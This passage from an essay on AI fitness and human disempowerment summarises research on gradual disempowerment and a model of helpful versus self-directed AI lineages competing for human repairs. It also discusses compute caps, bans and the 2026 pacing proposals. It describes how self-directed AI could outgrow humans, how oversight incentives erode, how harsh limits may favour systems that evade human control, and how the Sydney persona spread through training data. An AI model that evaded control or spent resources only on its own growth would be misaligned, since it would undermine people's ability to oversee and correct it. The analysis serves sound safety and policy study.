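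None of these studies measures fitness. They show who does a task well, but not who keeps the profit. An AI's owner may grow rich from its work without adding anything to it, even if people who add a great deal earn very little.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people to function. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also influence them just by being necessary. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society.

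Workers' pay makes up about 60% of economic output in the United States, and household spending accounts for about 70%. Companies pay people to work, and those people spend their pay on what they want. If AI systems do the work instead, the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people need. Wages might rise for years before this happens. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise while people still do the remaining tasks, then collapse before AI can do everything.

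Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen much as Moravec described, if AI companies in a booming economy outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

Customs and beliefs have always needed people to carry them, so a custom that ruined the communities practicing it usually disappeared with them. AI systems can now carry culture too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional, defensive character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for other models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, another company's model, easily slips into similar behavior. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly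 because machines reproduce it easily. A much more harmful pattern could spread the same way, even if it damaged every human community it reached.

Finally, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who need educated workers have a reason to build schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could take over much of this work and might obey every order. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which fund themselves with oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

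The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than total neglect of citizens. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little political power, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Retired people in rich democracies receive a large part of public spending although few of them work, partly because they vote and younger people expect to be old one day. But all these countries still depend on human workers, soldiers and officials to keep the state running.

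Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can easily rescue another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The income replaces lost wages, but the government no longer depends on citizens for money, while they depend on it for nearly everything.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption would give institutions time to adjust. But neither the gradual scenarios nor the fitness argument depends on endless progress. AI only has to become able to do most paid and official work more cheaply than people can.

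### Would generous states lose?

Even a government that wanted to support people might face rivals that didn't. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* imagines two states run by AI, in which humans no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second state becomes more powerful and might eventually take over the first, and later it might decide to do without its own people too.

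How large a disadvantage a generous state has depends on whether the cost of its generosity grows with its economy. Suppose two states each start with an output of 100 and would grow 10% a year if they reinvested everything. In the first year, the generous state spends 30 on its people and the other spends 5.

If both always spend the same share of their output, the generous state grows 7% a year and its rival 9.5%. The rival is twice as large after 30 years and ten times as large after 100. If the generous state instead spends a fixed 30 each year and its rival a fixed 5, these amounts soon become a small part of their growing output, and the rival is never more than 36% larger.

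This makes the argument much less decisive. A rich AI economy could keep a stable human population in comfort with very little effect on its growth, provided people didn't demand a constant share of its output. But if growth stopped because the states had run out of land or energy, reserving some of either for people would again be a lasting disadvantage.

Larger states don't always conquer smaller ones either. Luxembourg has survived beside far larger neighbors, and alliances and nuclear weapons can deter attacks. Until now, spending on people has also made states stronger, since healthy and educated people work and fight better. The thought experiment assumes this benefit is gone, and Scientific American concludes that humans should try to stay economically relevant.

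### What could still protect people

The economist David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage suggests that people would always have something to sell. Suppose an AI-run machine can make 100 designs or cook 50 meals in an hour, and a person can make one design or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook two meals, it could make four designs. Its owner would gain by buying the two meals from a person for three designs, and the person would get three designs for an hour's work instead of one.

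That guarantees trade, but not a living wage. The machine needs 0.04 hours to cook the two meals, so nobody would pay the person more for an hour's work than the price of 0.04 machine-hours. If a machine-hour costs $500 because chips and electricity are scarce, the person can earn up to $20 an hour, but if it costs $1, they can earn at most four cents. Comparative advantage would protect human workers as long as AI capacity remained scarce and expensive, and that capacity is growing quickly.

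People may also want humans to do some work, whatever machines can do. For example, millions follow chess tournaments between humans, although engines play much better. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and many people would rather hear a live singer than a recording.

Such preferences spread income among people, but do little to increase what humanity as a whole can buy from the AI economy. Suppose people receive $100 from the AI companies they own and spend 60% of all their income on one another's work. The same money then pays several people in turn, so their total income is 100 / (1 − 0.6), or $250. They spend the other 40%, or $100, on goods from the AI economy, which is no more than they received from the AI companies. Human demand for human work could give most people jobs and respect, but their food and energy would depend on someone having income from a source other than that work.

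Ownership could provide that income. If people as a group owned 10% of an economy that then grew twentyfold, their share could fall to 1% and they would still receive twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues agree that ownership, public redistribution or a basic income could keep people well off. But many people own almost nothing, so unless governments spread ownership more widely, the gains would go mostly to a small group. Owners who let AI systems make all their decisions might also lose control, even if they kept the income.

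Law can protect both income and basic needs. For example, governments could reserve farmland and electricity for households even if AI companies could pay more. Scientific American offers the hope that humans and machines might come to use different resources without such laws. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and machines, which don't need oxygen or organic food, might mine the outer planets. But humans and machines both use land and electricity on Earth, so people would still need enforceable rules.

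Ownership and law depend on governments continuing to enforce them, so votes are especially important. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so democracy doesn't automatically end when people stop being useful. But voters have more ways to resist being ignored while the government still needs their taxes and relies on human officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. It would therefore be safer to secure public ownership, income guarantees and limits on automated police and armies before governments can manage without people.

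## Holding down AI fitness instead of raising human fitness

Humans can improve their relative fitness by slowing AI systems down as well as by improving faster themselves. In the earlier example, AI instances grew 50% a year and caught up with humans after 17.5 years, or after about 22 years if humans grew 10% a year instead of 1%. With human growth still at 1%, halving AI growth to 25% would delay this to 32 years, and cutting it to 5% would delay it to 178 years.

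People already make many of the choices that determine AI growth. Investors choose which developers get money, operators choose how many copies to run, engineers choose which systems to restore after a failure, and regulators can order a system off the market. These choices are a form of selection, like the domestication of dogs, and raise the fitness of some AI lineages relative to others. How much this protects humans depends on how accurately they choose and how much AI systems still need them.

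### How repairs can reward helpful AI

Lo and Zhao built their model of coexistence around these two conditions. They count AI systems in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, and measure time in cycles of training and deployment that last from three months to a year. The model works as follows:

- An instance either helps humans, for example by providing public-health services, or is self-directed and spends everything on making more instances. Helping costs a fraction c of its resources. Each lineage passes on f, the share of its instances that help.
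- In each cycle, there is a probability p of a shock, such as a power failure, that hits every instance at once.
- After a shock, instances need repair. Humans repair a helpful instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- A lineage may also be able to repair itself. Its capacity to do so, as a fraction of human repair capacity, is q.

Suppose targeting is perfect, a shock has a probability of 0.02, and helping reduces a lineage's growth by 10% in each normal cycle. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal cycles, but the first shock wipes it out if it can't repair itself. A lineage that always helps survives every shock but grows more slowly in normal cycles. In the long run, a lineage that mixes the two behaviors outcompetes both.

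As with the nesting birds, the best mixture is the one with the highest average log growth:

average log growth = p × log(f + q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − c × f) + a constant

Raising f increases the first term, which covers recovery from shocks, and reduces the second, which covers normal cycles. At the best mixture, a small increase in f gains exactly as much as it loses:

p / (f + q) = (1 − p) × c / (1 − c × f)

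Solving for f gives

f = p / c − (1 − p) × q

If the lineage can't repair itself, the helpful share is 0.02 / 0.1, or 0.20. If it can repair itself a tenth as well as humans can (q = 0.1), the share falls to 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The share reaches zero when q is about 0.20, long before AI systems can do without humans entirely.

When targeting is imperfect, some repairs go to instances that didn't help, and the same steps lead to

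f = p / c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + q) / (2s − 1)

If the result is negative, selection favors no helping at all. With no self-repair, the share is zero at s ≈ 0.855, where 0.98 × (1 − s) / (2s − 1) equals 0.20. Choosing at random would give an accuracy of 0.5, so people could do much better than chance and still provide no incentive to help.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair relative to human repair | Helpful share |
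|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% |

AI's need for humans isn't enough by itself to make selection favor helping them. If helpful AI makes people richer and people then repair every system equally, self-directed lineages benefit just as much without helping.

These calculations leave out rewards in normal cycles, which can make a large difference. If people give the instances they favor a bonus equal to a fraction B of normal output, selection favors full helpfulness whenever (2s − 1) × B is at least c. Here, a bonus of 10% is enough with perfect targeting, and 12.5% is enough with 90% accuracy. Developers already earn more money when their systems are useful, so the calculations without rewards are probably too pessimistic about today's AI. But customers pay for what is useful to them, and that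 may harm other people.

### How the incentive can disappear

Growth in the number of AIs can weaken the incentive even if no system gets better at repairing itself. If the total amount of human repair is fixed, doubling the number of instances halves the human help each one gets, so q doubles. With perfect targeting, a rise in q from 0.05 to 0.1 and then to 0.2 reduces the helpful share from 15% to 10% and then to almost nothing. This applies to work such as replacing damaged hardware, but not to a software patch, which can restore any number of copies.

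A lineage can also spend resources on its own repair capacity instead of on helping. Selection then favors whichever provides more repair for the same resources. If self-repair gains even a slight advantage, the helpful share drops abruptly to zero. Companies have a commercial reason to develop self-repair, because outages cost them money.

Lo and Zhao may also be too optimistic in assuming that instances act independently, since copies with the same weights often behave alike. In an appendix, they consider a lineage whose instances all make the same choice in each cycle. This lineage can't mix the two behaviors, so selection favors either full helpfulness or none. With the same shock probability and helping cost, and perfect targeting, self-repair of 0.6% of human capacity is enough to eliminate helping.

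Targeting also takes effort from the people who do it. In the model, some humans check how AI systems behave before repairing them, and others don't. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, the people who check have fewer descendants, and checking eventually dies out. Real inspection habits don't depend on inheritance in this way, but companies face a similar problem, because a company that inspects its systems thoroughly pays the full cost while the public shares the benefit. Governments can largely solve this by making every company pay for inspections.

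### When faster human growth is enough

Even if selection favors some helping, it may not favor enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao describe human growth with a separate equation:

human growth = g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

The term g is standalone growth, the rate at which humans would grow without AI. Exposure, E, is the strength of AI's influence on human growth, and it increases with the number of AI instances per human. For each unit of exposure, helpful instances add b to human growth and self-directed ones subtract d.

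The culture objection can be read as a claim that people can raise g. Lo and Zhao treat g as a constant, so their model can't test that claim, but the equation does show when a higher value would save humans. If AI does more good than harm, humans grow at any level of exposure. Otherwise, let n be the net harm per unit of exposure, (1 − f) × d − f × b. Human growth is then g − E × n, which is positive only if

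g > E × n

If exposure has a maximum, humans could ensure their survival by raising g above that maximum times n. If it has no maximum, it will eventually exceed g / n for any finite g, and the human population will shrink from then on.

Suppose 10% of AI instances help, and b and d are both 2% a year. The net harm is then 0.9 × 2% − 0.1 × 2%, or 1.6% a year per unit of exposure.

| Standalone human growth per year | Actual growth at exposure 1 | Actual growth at exposure 5 | Exposure at which decline begins |
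|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.6% | −7% | 0.6 |
| 2% | +0.4% | −6% | 1.3 |
| 5% | +3.4% | −3% | 3.1 |
| 10% | +8.4% | +2% | 6.3 |

Increasing standalone growth from 1% to 2% turns decline into growth if exposure stops rising at 1, but if exposure rises forever, even 10% standalone growth only postpones the decline.

Lo and Zhao state the same condition as a required share of helpful AI:

f > (d − g / E_max) / (b + d)

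Here E_max is the maximum exposure. With standalone growth of 1% and a maximum exposure of 1, more than 25% of instances have to help. If exposure has no maximum, more than half have to help, however fast humans could grow alone.

The proof assumes that AI systems can outgrow the standalone human rate without human repairs. If people could raise g above the AI growth rate while AI was still scarce, exposure might never become high. Under the equation, a single large increase in g can't permanently offset unbounded exposure, but a continuing rise could, provided g always stayed ahead of E × n.

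Laws could cap people's exposure to competition from AI, for instance by reserving farmland and electricity for humans. An ordinary improvement in human technology might then be enough for humans to keep up, so such laws make the culture objection much easier to defend.

### Dependence and luck

In this model, an AI population that can't repair itself can't drive human numbers to zero, even if most of it is harmful. As humans decline, they make fewer repairs, so shocks destroy more AI systems and the harm to humans falls. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because even a tiny human population can recover in this model, as in the two-competitor one.

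When AI systems can repair themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same settings and starting populations, in which a larger human population could make more repairs. In 52% of the runs, enough AI became helpful within ten human generations to secure lasting human population growth. In one of these runs, five shocks in the first human generation held back AI growth while humans became numerous enough to influence it. In another run, with only one early shock, the human population shrank toward zero. Deliberately slowing AI might give people the same advantage without relying on chance shocks.

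To hold AI back, people also have to be able to manage without it. Lo and Zhao model this separately in an appendix, without changing g in the growth equation. In that model, people can keep skills that don't depend on AI, which lowers their reproduction in normal times but protects them when AI fails. The favored share of independent people is the probability that AI fails in a given human generation, divided by the proportion by which independence lowers reproduction. If independence lowers reproduction by 30% and AI fails in 12% of generations, the favored share is 40%.

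In Lo and Zhao's example, 40% is the threshold at which people can restrict self-directed AI strongly enough that helping humans benefits an AI more than acting for itself. If AI becomes more reliable, people keep fewer independent skills and lose the ability to impose those restrictions. Culture could preserve the skills anyway, as navies do when they teach officers to navigate by the stars. These skills would protect humans mainly by limiting AI fitness, whether or not they made humans grow faster. But very harsh restrictions can backfire, because they may favor systems that evade human control rather than systems that help.

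Nobody has good estimates of the numbers in the coexistence model. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming no self-repair and no maximum on exposure. The share of helpful AI was high enough for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations, and in 36% when people also gave helpful AI a 20% bonus. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities of survival, but they suggest that rewarding helpful AI in normal times could matter a great deal.

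### Caps, bans and a single system

The coexistence model defines an AI instance as an amount of computing power, so a cap on computing power limits the AI population. The cap also keeps exposure down and prevents human repairs from being spread too thinly. In the two-competitor example with a human capacity of 20 billion, any cap below 40 billion instances would let humans survive. A cap on chips alone might not limit AI's pressure on people, because newer chips can use more electricity. Limiting the electricity and land that AI uses would restrict that pressure directly.

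A single aligned system, which both Bostrom and Millidge favor, would have no rivals, so helping people would not put it at a disadvantage. But if operators adapted copies to different jobs and kept the most profitable versions, selection would resume among them. To prevent this, the operators would have to regularly restore every copy from the same tested original. People would also no longer be able to choose which lineage to repair, and no other system could take over if this one failed.

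Governments could also ban some kinds of AI, which would reduce those kinds' fitness to zero wherever the ban was effective. kh's case for human improvement relies on such a ban. Enforcement would have to be nearly complete, because if a ban eliminated 90% of an AI population and the rest kept growing 50% a year, the population would regain its old size in under six years.

### Pacing proposals in 2026

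Most current proposals would slow AI rather than ban it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level appear. The article followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

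Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities must improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. In Lo and Zhao's terms, these requirements would improve targeting accuracy. The government could also block the release or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

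Amodei also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, and the estimates are very uncertain. The delay is modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

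A two-month delay would leave an AI population that grows 50% a year about 6.5% smaller on any later date. Growth would then continue at the same rate, so the delay would postpone the day AI caught up with humans by only two months. Halving the growth rate would postpone it by almost 15 years. Waiting periods would therefore have to be much longer, or be combined with other limits, to change relative fitness substantially.

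Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects that, if continued, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The extra time may still help fix that particular model.

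Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Landymore, Altman said the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grew. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to combining the culture objection with restraint on AI. People could safely allow more capable AI if they became more capable themselves, and would have to hold AI back until they did.

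The difficulty is measuring capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI systems well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

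Ivanov estimates the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models improved overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a considerable achievement, but companies might then put more effort into improving their models in ways the cap doesn't restrict. Limiting each system's capability also wouldn't limit how many copies run or how much land and power they use.

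The most ambitious proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes delaying superintelligence until 2040. AI research would become public, dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, and countries would be able to destroy one another's AI computing power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted decisively. Ten more years would give people far more time to adapt than a waiting period would. But having dozens of leading companies would also strengthen selection, so the limits would have to apply to all of them.

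### Whether competition erodes the limits

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power, and one grows 40% a year while the other grows 50%. After ten years, the slower one has a third of their combined computing power. If a law holds both to 40%, they stay equal. A binding rule can therefore lower the fitness of AI without putting careful developers at a disadvantage to careless ones.

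The main agreement so far in the United States is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed it in September and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might help people choose among AI systems, but a company under pressure from a rival can abandon a voluntary promise.

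Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If caution attracts enough skilled staff and customers, it reduces a company's relative fitness little or not at all. This is plausible for precautions that require little sacrifice, though the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from its reputation for safety. Competition is less likely to reward a long pause, during which a rival could gain a decisive lead.

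Competition between countries is harder to regulate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly if China is determined to race. Lifland and colleagues add that American restraint would slow Chinese companies somewhat, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

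Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says slowing down is inadequate and compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver needs to stop, because driving more slowly only delays the fall. The argument is strong if a single mistake could be fatal. If the main danger is a gradual loss of resources, slower growth is more useful, because people can correct mistakes along the way.

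An international limit on computing power has some chance of working because only a few manufacturers make advanced chips, and large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect software improvements that let companies do more with the same chips, so governments would probably have to tighten the limit from time to time.

They would also have to decide what follows a temporary limit. Lo and Zhao consider what happens if controls end and people then repair helpful and self-directed AI equally. If helping reduces fitness by 5% per cycle and shocks are rare, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles, or one human generation. A pause can give people time to set up accurate inspections and rewards for helpful AI, but these have to continue after the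 pause ends.
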